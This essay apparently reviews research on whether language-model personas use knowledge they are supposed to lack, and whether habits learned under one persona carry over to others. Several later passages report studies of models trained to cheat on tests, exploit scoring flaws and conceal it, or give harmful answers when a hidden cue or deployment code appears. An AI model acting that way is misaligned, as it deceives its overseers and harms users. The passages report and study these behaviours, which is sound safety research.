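An experimenter can state in a language model's prompt that a character doesn't know a fact, then ask the character whether she knows it and check whether it affects her other answers. Lee and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that pointed to a problem with such characters. Ahn and colleagues found in *TimeChara* that characters revealed things from after the moment in which they were supposed to be living. Gupta and colleagues found in *Bias Runs Deep* that models playing a persona acted on associations they explicitly denied.

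Later experiments found the same problem in many models, though some models mostly avoid it. The experiments fall into two groups, depending on whether the fact is in the network's weights or in the prompt.

### Rating products the persona has never heard of

Some researchers now give questionnaires to language models instead of people, with one model answering as a thousand different respondents. For this to work, a model playing someone who knows nothing about a product has to rate it as that person would. Lee and colleagues tested this with 178 obscure but real items, such as supplements, food additives and companies, each paired with an invented counterpart. In reference sources, 88 of the real items had a favourable record and 90 had an unfavourable one. Five commercial models (three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of Gemini 3.5) rated the items on a seven-point scale while playing people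 with little knowledge of the subject.

In the main condition, the prompt also said that the persona had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models, in character, whether they knew it, neither claimed to in any of 96 questions. (The questions covered 24 items, four times each.)

The ratings were less consistent with ignorance. In a separate experiment with the same instruction, personas rated favourable real items an average of 0.324 points higher than the items' twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 across the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins. The average difference was still 0.229 without the ten items that had the largest differences, so a few unusual products don't explain the result.

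The denials and the ratings came from separate runs, so they don't show a single persona denying that she knows an item and then rating it as if she did. Another part of the experiment comes closer to showing this. The researchers did not tell the persona that she had never heard of the item. They asked whether she recognised it, either just before or just after she rated it, and kept only the trials in which she said no. The gap persisted, at 0.391 points when the question came first and 0.467 when it came last.

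The gap between the ratings of real items and their twins is small compared with what the network could have produced. In one condition, the low-knowledge personas rated the real favourable items 3.89 on average and their twins 3.37, while personas described as experts rated the real items 5.51. The low-knowledge personas' ratings of the real items were therefore about a quarter of the way from their ratings of the twins to the experts' ratings. The prompt in that condition did not say that the persona had never heard of the item, and the gap was smaller when it did. The instruction seems to suppress most but not all of the effect of stored knowledge.

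### Familiarity or reputation?

A real item could score higher than its twin because the network has stored something good about it, or just because its name is familiar. Lee and colleagues used the unfavourable items to separate these possibilities. An unfavourable real item should also score above its twin if only familiarity matters, but below it if reputation matters.

Let d₊ be the average difference between real items and their twins for favourable items, and d₋ the same difference for unfavourable ones. The researchers split these into two parts:

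F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

F is the symmetric part, which both kinds of item share. S is the valence part, which depends on whether an item's record is good or bad.

For household chemicals, d₊ was +0.285 and d₋ was −0.565. The symmetric part is therefore (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140, and the valence part is (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425. Personas who had supposedly never heard of these chemicals rated the ones with a good record above their twins and the hazardous ones below theirs. Familiarity alone could not push ratings in both directions. The other domains gave different results:

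| Domain | Favourable items (d₊) | Unfavourable items (d₋) | Symmetric part (F) | Valence part (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

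The results for brands were almost the opposite of those for household chemicals. Companies with a bad record scored 0.631 points above invented companies, meaning the personas were more willing to buy from them. Averaged over all six domains, unfavourable items scored only 0.077 above their twins, which was not reliably different from zero. Someone who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that unfavourable facts do not leak.

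Lee and colleagues suggest that the results differed between domains because the questions did. They asked how safe each household chemical was, which a documented hazard answers directly, but for brands they asked how likely the persona was to buy from the company. This explanation is plausible, but they grouped the domains this way only after seeing the overall average. The products differed as well as the questions, and each domain had only 10 to 16 pairs of each kind. Asking both questions about the same items would be a better test.

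The formulas also assume that familiarity raises the ratings of good and bad items equally, and that good and bad records have effects of the same size. Under these assumptions, the −0.140 for household chemicals would mean that familiarity makes a chemical seem less safe. A simpler explanation is that a known hazard lowers a safety rating more than a good record raises it. If so, the two parts do not fully separate familiarity from reputation. But the hazardous chemicals were rated below their twins, and that result does not depend on the formulas.

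### Could the names alone explain it?

"Psyllium husk", unlike its twin "Psyllyer humb", contains an ordinary word for the outer layer of a seed. Someone who had never heard of either might reasonably infer from the name that psyllium husk was a natural plant product and rate it higher, without knowing anything about psyllium. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design a test to separate such inferences from knowledge.

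The researchers tried to make the names similar, with some success. When they divided the twins into four groups by plausibility, favourable real items scored between 0.290 and 0.699 points higher than their twins in every group, including the most plausible. But in the larger bank from which the items came, real and invented names differed more in their number of tokens than the researchers had intended. For household chemicals, names could explain the results only if real names sounded safer than their twins when the chemical is safe and more dangerous when it is hazardous. That could happen, since the name of a hazardous chemical may contain a part that is alarming in itself and that its twin lacks.

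Familiarity is a different kind of rival explanation, because if a name seems familiar from the training text, stored information is still affecting a persona who has supposedly never seen the name. This would be much weaker leakage than using the fact that psyllium is a source of fibre, and it would resemble priming in a patient who denies having seen a word.

Lee and colleagues did not test any people, so it is uncertain how much of the 0.324-point difference is leakage. If people who had never heard of psyllium husk also rated it about 0.3 points above "Psyllyer humb", the personas' ratings would match real ignorance and there would be no leak to explain. I expect the names to account for some of the difference, but probably not for the opposite results with safe and hazardous chemicals.

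Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, show that human scores are useful for judging how realistic a persona's performance is. They had 2,359 Norwegian pupils' answers to reading-comprehension questions, and asked six models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might make mistakes. The pupils in the main comparison group got 68.7% right, while the models got 95.6 to 98.5%. The study tested reading skill with the text in the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether models use facts their personas deny knowing.

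### Questions that Shakespeare should not be able to answer

The survey personas gave away stored facts only through small changes in their ratings. Other characters state such facts outright. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had six models play historical characters and asked them about modern things, such as smartphones, and about people and fictional characters from later times. (Their historical characters oddly include the film boxer Rocky Balboa.)

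For example, the researchers asked a model playing Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. He should say no. In a separate run, they asked who taught her to play chess and gave five options. Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question", but one of the other options is the true answer, the custodian at her orphanage. The last two columns show how often a model gave the correct "no" in the first run and then failed to abstain in the second:

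| Model | Correct "no" overall | Then answered about modern things | Then answered about later people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the two newest models, did well with modern things. After correctly saying that the character did not know what a smartphone was, they rarely explained what to do when its battery dies, though both could easily have done so. This is good evidence that a persona can avoid using knowledge that the model has but the character lacks.

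With later people and characters, GPT-5.5 did the opposite. It recognised the limit for 643 of 732 questions and, going by the published percentages, abstained on none of them. This sharp contrast makes me suspect the model treated the two kinds of question as different tasks. The prompt told it both to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say. These instructions conflict in a question about Beth Harmon's teacher, because Shakespeare could not know the correct answer. They hardly conflict in a question about what Shakespeare usually does with a smartphone, because it has no true answer. Part of the 87.8% may therefore come from the conflicting instructions, and Han and colleagues could check this by removing the request for a correct answer.

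A model can also fail to abstain without using a stored fact. Among the 643 cases, GPT-5.5 chose the true answer 519 times. The researchers then asked the same question with the model playing the character concerned (Beth Harmon in this example), and it answered correctly in 510 of those cases, so the network had stored the facts and used them. GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 of its 588 cases and a wrong one in nearly all the rest. Random choice among the four substantive answers would have produced the true one about 140 times.

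A score this far below chance might mean that GPT-4o was avoiding the truth, as a person feigning ignorance might, or only that "a famous author of chess books" suits Shakespeare better than an orphanage custodian. Han and colleagues checked for stored knowledge only where a model had picked the true answer, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o had the fact stored. Its results are mostly evidence that it invented answers, not that it leaked facts the persona should not know.

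Han and colleagues also asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation. When it had already said that Shakespeare did not know Beth Harmon, it abstained on 80.6% of the later questions, up from 10.4%. They caution that it may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. That may be good enough for someone who wants the character to behave as though he had never heard of her. The result also means that asking a persona what it knows can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

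### Answering as if it were an earlier year

Researchers can also test suppression by telling a model to answer as though its training had ended on an earlier date. They want this to work so they can test a model's forecasts on past events without waiting years for new ones.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. The instructions changed the model's answer as intended for about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about something that had changed, such as who is president. They worked for only 19.2% of questions that didn't ask about a later event but whose answers were affected by it. For instance, a model given a 2018 cutoff should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, but to do so it has to ignore the pandemic that delayed them, which the question doesn't mention.

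The researchers also asked for definitions of words with newer meanings, such as "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. They report success for 70.0% of these words, but they counted any shift in the definition towards the older meaning as a success, however slight. A meaningless change of wording might therefore pass about half the time.

Better prompts improve these results. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and then recall a few relevant facts from before it. On questions about whether a historical event had occurred, this raised the success rate of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 72.0 to 89.5%. The model had dated all these events correctly without a cutoff, so the improvement did not come from ignorance of them. However, the correct answer to every scored question was "no", so a model that always answered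 "no" would have scored 100%. A fair test would also include events from before the cutoff, which the model should acknowledge.

Their results for indirect questions are more informative, because denying everything would not help a model answer these. The same method raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. But the baseline is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. If any change of answer counts as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of the indirect questions in this study with the plain cutoff instruction, and on only 14.4% in the earlier study with what should be the same instruction. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, the 19.2% should not be taken as a general rate.

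Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared instructed ignorance with actual ignorance. They told nine models to estimate the probability of events using only knowledge from before January 2023. For 201 questions, the outcome was known before any model's training data ended. For 276, it became known only after all nine models' training data had ended. No model could have learned the outcomes of the second set in training, so those questions serve as a never-exposed control.

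The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Without the instruction, models did much better on events they could have read about than on events they couldn't have. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters found the two sets of events about equally difficult, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

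The remaining 52% probably overstates the leak somewhat. A forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would find events in 2025 harder to predict than events in 2023, because they are further off. The human scores do not correct for this because people made their forecasts shortly after each question opened.

Another comparison by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions. For events in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events that neither could have read about, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21), so a difference in general ability probably does not explain the gap. This is only one pair of models, but the result supports the conclusion that stored outcomes still affect forecasts after a model is told to ignore them.

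The models' written reasoning seldom revealed that they were using facts they said they did not know. In an audit, over 98% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Comparing a persona's answers with those of a model that lacks the fact is therefore a better test than reading the persona's reasoning.

It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of indirect questions, compared with about 15% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But in the study by Asai and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success, and they suspect that it made the model bring up later events. Li and colleagues found a somewhat larger remaining gap in their three reasoning models than in the other six (0.086 versus 0.064). Reasoning can help a model work out what would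 follow if an event had not happened, but it also gives the model more chances to mention the event.

In *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) prompted models to play pupils who had lost some mathematical skills and kept others. They report that this can work, though how well depends on the model. But when a simulated pupil gets fractions wrong on request, the network may still be using the skill, because it may need the right answer to be reliably wrong.

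### Secrets in the scene

In a game, a language model may receive a record of everything that happens in a scene and then speak as a character who witnessed only part of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the character's answers draw only on that part. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, so the model must infer that the character can't answer.

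Each scene has a twin with a different object in a different place. Zhang counts how often a reply names something from its own scene and subtracts how often it names something from the twin. A model that always guessed "warehouse" would gain a point in the warehouse scene and lose one in its twin, so its guesses would cancel out.

Across 11 models whose weights anyone can download, characters used information from speech they could not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The difference was 72 points for English speech that the prompt marked as inaudible. One character described such speech as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, characters almost never named the hidden object or place.

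Most models interpreted the character's limit correctly. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes when asked out of character whether the character could understand the speech, and the leak was still 68 points in the scenes where the model answered correctly. Nine models did similarly well for inaudible speech. The other two were often wrong, so part of their leak comes from misreading the prompt.

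Some of the 67 points may be due to the prompt only listing the character's languages, which left the model to infer that the character did not speak Spanish. Stating outright that the character did not speak the language lowered the leak by 33 points, but six models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. A more general instruction to respect the limits of a character's knowledge roughly halved the leak in two of the three models that received it and had no effect on the third.

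The size of the leak also depended on the question. It was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said and 53 when the companion asked whether the character had caught it. It was still 50 points when the question was what to do next, so the hidden fact came out even when nobody asked for it.

These characters seldom denied knowledge. Most talked as though they had heard and understood everything, although the model's separate answers, given out of character, were that they could not have. A few denied knowledge and revealed it in the same reply, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." With the plain sentence in the prompt, only about 5% of replies combined a denial with the hidden content. The study is therefore strong evidence that characters use information they should not have, but weaker evidence about whether they use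 information they themselves deny having.

Speaking in the first person does not seem to be the main cause of the leak. When Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, the leak was only about 6 points lower than in role-play. Zhang suggests that models have learned from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters fail to notice. This explanation fits the result, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

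Hidden facts also affected what characters did. In a second set of scenes, four of the open-weight models played characters who had to choose one of two places to search. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other changed how often characters chose the first place by 49 to 63 points, depending on whether the fact came from unheard speech, a foreign language, an unseen action or a private message. This test is closer to the indirect tests for patients, because the character does not have to mention the fact.

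### Models that kept the secret, until the format changed

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, and five of them rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within about 1 point of the guessing level in all four main conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 leaked at most 5.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages and 36 when it marked the speech as not understood.

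When the character could understand the speech, the five models reported it about 99% of the time, so they were not just keeping quiet about everything. The test with historical events had no such control, and including one makes this result much more convincing. These models can evidently work out what a character has perceived and write her lines accordingly. Letting Sonnet reason for longer reduced its 26 points to 3, with no loss when the character was fluent. For most of the open-weight models, reasoning made little difference.

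But a model that did well with one prompt format could do badly with another. Zhang's second set of scenes used a shorter, plainer prompt, with which Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked no unheard speech and Sonnet leaked it at 0.5 points. Zhang then replaced four features of this prompt with those from the first set: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the companion's question. With all four changed, Gemini rose to 21 points and Sonnet to 13. Changing only the layout or only the character description did not affect Gemini, while each of the four changes alone raised Sonnet's figure by 8 to 15 points. The other four models stayed at 1 point or below.

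Two open-weight models were much more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Changing only the layout raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and changing only the character description raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. Similar jumps occurred on 96 new scenes. None of these changes indicated that the character could now hear the speech.

The results for the proprietary models are encouraging but narrower than a score of zero suggests. Four models held up under every change Zhang tried on them, but Gemini would also have seemed perfect if Zhang had used only the plainer prompt. Zhang ran each test once on each proprietary model, in short scenes with a single secret. A long game with many characters might cause failures that these scenes don't.

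### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

GPT-6 Sol almost never repeated a hidden sentence, while all five models in the survey experiment rated real products above invented ones. This might mean that recent models can ignore what is in the prompt but not what is in their weights.

The measures are too different to support that conclusion. Zhang counted a leak only when a reply named the hidden object or place. By that standard, the survey personas did not leak either, since they never claimed to know an item. A character who did not mention the warehouse might still be slightly more likely to walk towards it. The search test could have detected this, but Zhang did not run it on the proprietary models.

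The study of historical characters is more comparable, because GPT-5.5 stated stored facts outright in it. But that study used an earlier model and a multiple-choice quiz with an ambiguous instruction. A fair comparison would use the same model, persona and question for both kinds of fact. For example, researchers could describe an invented supplement in a part of the prompt that the persona cannot see, then ask her to rate it, psyllium husk and the twin of each.

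Leaks from the prompt would be easier to prevent whatever such a test found, because leaving the hidden events out of the prompt stopped the leaks in Zhang's scenes.

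## Does what a model learns under one persona reach another?

Researchers can use the learn-and-switch design of the clinical experiments on a language model. They fine-tune the model under one persona, further adjusting its trained weights on new examples, then change the persona and test for what it learned. They can also test a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which is a better control than any group of volunteers.

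In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to follow a different policy under each persona, and the models could then describe each persona's policy without mixing the policies up. But this training gave the models examples of which policy belonged to which persona. A harder test is to train only one persona and see how the others behave.

### Goblins under one prompt and another

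Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test systematically in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to take up one of four habits: mentioning goblins whatever the question, confirming a user's arithmetic, cheating on programming tests, or reasoning briefly. Each version was trained with a single system prompt before every example, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of an angel, a merchant or an amnesiac. Two models, four habits and 15 prompts gave 120 trained versions, and the researchers tested each under its own prompt and others.

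Some habits spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Other prompts kept the habit almost entirely to themselves. The table gives averages for three training prompts. Its last two columns come from models that first learned the same habit with no system prompt at all:

| Habit | Trained under one prompt: same prompt | Trained under one prompt: other prompts | Trained with no prompt: other prompts | Trained with no prompt, then under one: other prompts |
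|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% | 46.4% | 68.0% |
| Confirming wrong answers | 67.1% | 46.1% | 52.3% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on tests | 78.0% | 27.0% | 64.5% | 71.0% |

The goblin figures are the easiest to interpret, because an untrained model seldom mentions goblins. An untrained model may well confirm some wrong answers, though, so the training might not account for all of the 46.1%.

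The last two columns show that how much training under one prompt affects replies under others depends on the model's earlier training. A model trained only under one prompt mentioned goblins in 0.4% of its replies under the others. In a model first trained without a prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. An experimenter who tested only one of these models could have concluded that personas share what they learn or that they don't, depending on the model.

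Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona which influences all the others, so a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others if that prompt brings out something close to the default. Before training, they measured how much the network's internal activity under each prompt differed from its activity with no system prompt. The larger the difference, the more the habit stayed limited to the prompt it was trained under (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

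The researchers also tried to change a persona's distance from the default. Using a prompt that described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", they first trained the model to respond as it would with no prompt, which removed nearly all of the distance by their measure. They then taught the habits. The extra step eliminated the gap in cheating between the mentor prompt and other prompts, which was 18.5 percentage points without it. The gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for confirming wrong answers, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Distance from the default therefore explains some of the variation but leaves much of it unexplained.

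OpenAI discovered by accident that ChatGPT had a habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal used to train it favoured replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Both findings can be true because mentions that start out rare can rise by that proportion and still be rare.

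Oddly, the habit stayed within the mentor persona but spread beyond the Nerdy one, even though the mentor prompt in the laboratory study copies the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. Later training may explain the difference. Developers often reuse a model's replies as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did. If the examples caused this, the spread was more like reading the word list to the second identity as well than like transfer between personas in the clinical sense.

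### Habits learned from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) has a design closer to a test in which two identities each learn their own list. The researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In half of them, a friendly helper started talking about bees when someone told him not to do something. In the other half, the helper was dismissive and talked about crows. The researchers then chatted with the model's ordinary Assistant about other things.

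When a user told the Assistant not to do something, the Assistant mentioned the friendly helper's animal about 50% of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10%. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, so the difference isn't due to bees being easier to learn.

As the Assistant, the model showed little of the dismissive character's habit, but the pattern reversed when a system prompt made the model dismissive. The weights held both habits, and the persona affected which one appeared. A weak result under one persona is therefore poor evidence that the network never learned something.

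One objection is that the model learned the stories by writing them as the Assistant, in reply to requests for a story, so both lessons in a way involved the Assistant. But the pattern was largely the same in a base model (one with no training as an assistant), where the researchers used sample dialogues to bring out friendly and dismissive personas.

The Assistant could adopt a character's preference even when the character never stated it. In another experiment, the helpers in the stories always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that hinted they liked or disliked the work. The Assistant then chose between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. Its probability of choosing the spreadsheet task was 66% after stories in which helpers liked spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which helpers disliked them.

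A trained habit can also transfer to another persona but go unnoticed in tests that don't include its trigger. In a third experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories had a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. After training on the stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite.

These experiments mostly trained habits and preferences, while the clinical studies used word lists to teach facts. A closer counterpart to the clinical studies would teach a model invented facts under one persona, such as the name of a lighthouse keeper in a town that doesn't exist. A second persona would then be asked to recall the name and to pick it from a list. Testing the model before training would show how often it guesses correctly. Facts might spread more easily than the goblin habit, since any persona could fittingly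 give the right name when asked, but the goblin results are a good reason not to assume this.

### The assistant and the user

A chatbot's network can also write the user's lines. Developers normally stop it before it does, but researchers can let it continue.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to conceal this when asked. When the model wrote the user's lines, it sometimes revealed information that it withheld as the Assistant. The information carried over to the user persona without the concealment, presumably because the model had practised concealment only in the Assistant's replies.

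This is the nearest model counterpart to one identity reporting what another denies, but the effect isn't dependable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried the same method on three models trained to hold secrets. Success depended heavily on what the Assistant had just said and on the opening words the researchers supplied for the user. One opening they tried, "The secret side constraint reveals:", presupposes a secret. When the user's lines reveal nothing, a poor choice of opening may be the reason.

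The assistant's preferences can also affect what a model predicts in the user's turn. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a test that Marks, Lindsey and Olah had tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user's message describes a harmless task and a harmful one, says that a coin flip will decide between them, and ends just before the result. Nothing in the message makes heads or tails more likely, and most base models treated the coin as fair. After training as assistants, Llama-3.1-8B gave the harmless task a 54% chance and Qwen-2.5-14B gave it an 83% chance.

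Nguyen then tested versions of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned to give reckless advice. They had trained the models only on the Assistant's replies, and the user's messages were ordinary requests. The probability of the harmless task in the user's message fell to 43% after training on extreme sports advice and to about 42% after training on financial advice. It also fell in two larger Qwen models, though they still favoured the harmless task. Training on the Assistant's replies had therefore changed what the models predicted the user would say.

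Nguyen leaves open what this means. The Assistant's preference may affect how the network predicts other speakers, or training may have changed the network's predictions in general. In the second case, nothing passed from one persona to another, because the preference never belonged to a persona.

### Why a shared network can still keep a habit to one persona

A model's personas normally share its weights, but each reply also depends on the context. Suppose every training example begins with a description of a playful mentor and ends with a reply about goblins. The model could learn to mention goblins always, or only when the prompt describes a playful mentor. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so the examples alone do not determine which one it learns.

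Extra training can rule out the first rule. While teaching the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", Zhao and colleagues penalized any change in how the model responded without a system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. All the prompts still used the same weights, but the habit now depended on the training prompt as a cue.

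The cue can also be a meaningless string. In another experiment, a model learned to give bad financial advice under a training prompt that only stated a "deployment code" of letters and digits. With the penalty, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 61.3% of the time when the code was present and 4.6% when other prompts replaced it. A gap like this is therefore not enough on its own to show that a model has two personalities with separate values.

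Cues can also form unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained something poisonous. The model then gave no harmful or hostile answers to standard questions unrelated to cooking. When one question was changed so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful or hostile.

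In the same study, other models learned from a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the figure was 25.0%. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this kind of response. A persona that behaves well on a standard test may therefore behave badly when the prompt resembles its training data.

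Some developers deliberately tie unwanted behaviour to a cue through inoculation prompting, in which they ask for the behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with a similar form could still bring the behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an attempt to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing an invented word. Negating the prompt, or replacing the word with an English synonym, often still produced the behaviour, though this varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returned most under prompts that put the network in an internal state closest to the training context.

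This pattern looks more like context-dependent memory than like two separate memories, because the boundary between personas is rarely sharp. Divers in one experiment, for example, remembered words better in the place where they had learned them.

### What would make a persona ignorant?

Telling a model to play an ignorant persona leaves the information in the network, and so does training it to give a particular reply to a cue. The persona is truly ignorant only if the information doesn't reach the computation that produces its replies.

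Zhang kept characters from using facts in the prompt that they shouldn't know. A game's records can state who hears, sees or understands each event, and Zhang used these records to rewrite the prompt from the character's point of view. If Alex hides something where the character can't see it properly, her prompt says only that Alex "appears to put something away". Across the 11 open-weight models, use of the hidden facts fell from 60.7 to zero percentage points above guessing. In the models that took the search test, the hidden facts no longer affected where characters looked. Characters still reported what they were allowed to know.

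Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the part they could have observed in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the prompt described that part.

The rewritten scenes leave out the network's only source of information about where Alex put the object. The same method can't make a character ignorant of Peru's capital, because that fact is stored in the network's weights.

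Asking the model to do the filtering is less reliable. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list, which reduced leaks by about 65%. But in 39 to 93% of cases, six of the models included speech that the character could not hear. Even when the list omits the secret, the secret is still in the prompt, so the character is only failing to report it.

Some role-playing systems keep a separate memory for each character and give the model only the relevant one. Zhang describes MENTOR (2026) as a system of this kind that stops information flowing between roles. *Staying In Character* (2026) introduces ReverieMem, a system that records which characters in a book can see each fact. *MemRole* (2026) gives a character summaries of earlier scenes in which she was physically present.

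Like the personalities ICD-10 describes, each character in these systems has its own memories, but only as text stored outside the network. If the system sorts the memories correctly, a character's prompt contains no other character's memories. MemRole's rule would not always sort them correctly, since the character in Zhang's scene was present when the mechanics spoke Spanish. A language model also writes the summaries, and it could translate the sentence for her. If the book was in the training data, the network may have learned the ending, whatever the stored memory contains.

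*Staying In Character* tests for such failures with 4,386 multiple-choice questions, which a character should answer if she could know the fact and refuse otherwise. But a refusal is a kind of denial, so we would need an indirect test, such as the product ratings Lee and colleagues collected, to show whether the fact still influences her.

Giving personas separate weights creates a stronger barrier between them. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), each persona has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared network. Training one persona changes only its adapter, so the training doesn't affect another persona unless someone combines their adapters or puts the first persona's words into the other's prompt. Both personas can still draw on everything the shared network learned beforehand. Researchers could teach a fact to one adapter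 and test another, which would give them a control that was never exposed to the fact, something hard to get for stored knowledge.

A separate adapter doesn't isolate a persona if it can read another persona's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) deliberately used this access by adding an "honest" persona in an adapter that switches on only after the main model has replied and works from the same internal states. When tested on a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and hide that it did so, the honest persona identified the specific flaw. It needed training to do this, so the result doesn't show that an untrained persona would have revealed the information unprompted. But it is good evidence that the information remained accessible despite the concealment.

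To keep a fact out of the shared weights too, developers can train a model only on text from before the fact existed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. If no later text gets into the training data, later events are absent from the weights and no persona can recall them, so the method can't make one persona ignorant and another informed unless each runs on a different model.

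It is difficult to keep later material out of the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which scanning had left in the files. A larger model from the same line of work showed knowledge from after its supposed cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) says that the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions must also predate the cutoff, since a fact can enter at either stage.

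*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites some evidence of how models behave when they really don't know something. Gao and colleagues gave models only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. The probability of any answer other than "unknown" collapsed for dates after the training data ended. In contrast, Li and colleagues found that models that only follow an instruction to forget keep much of their advantage on past events.

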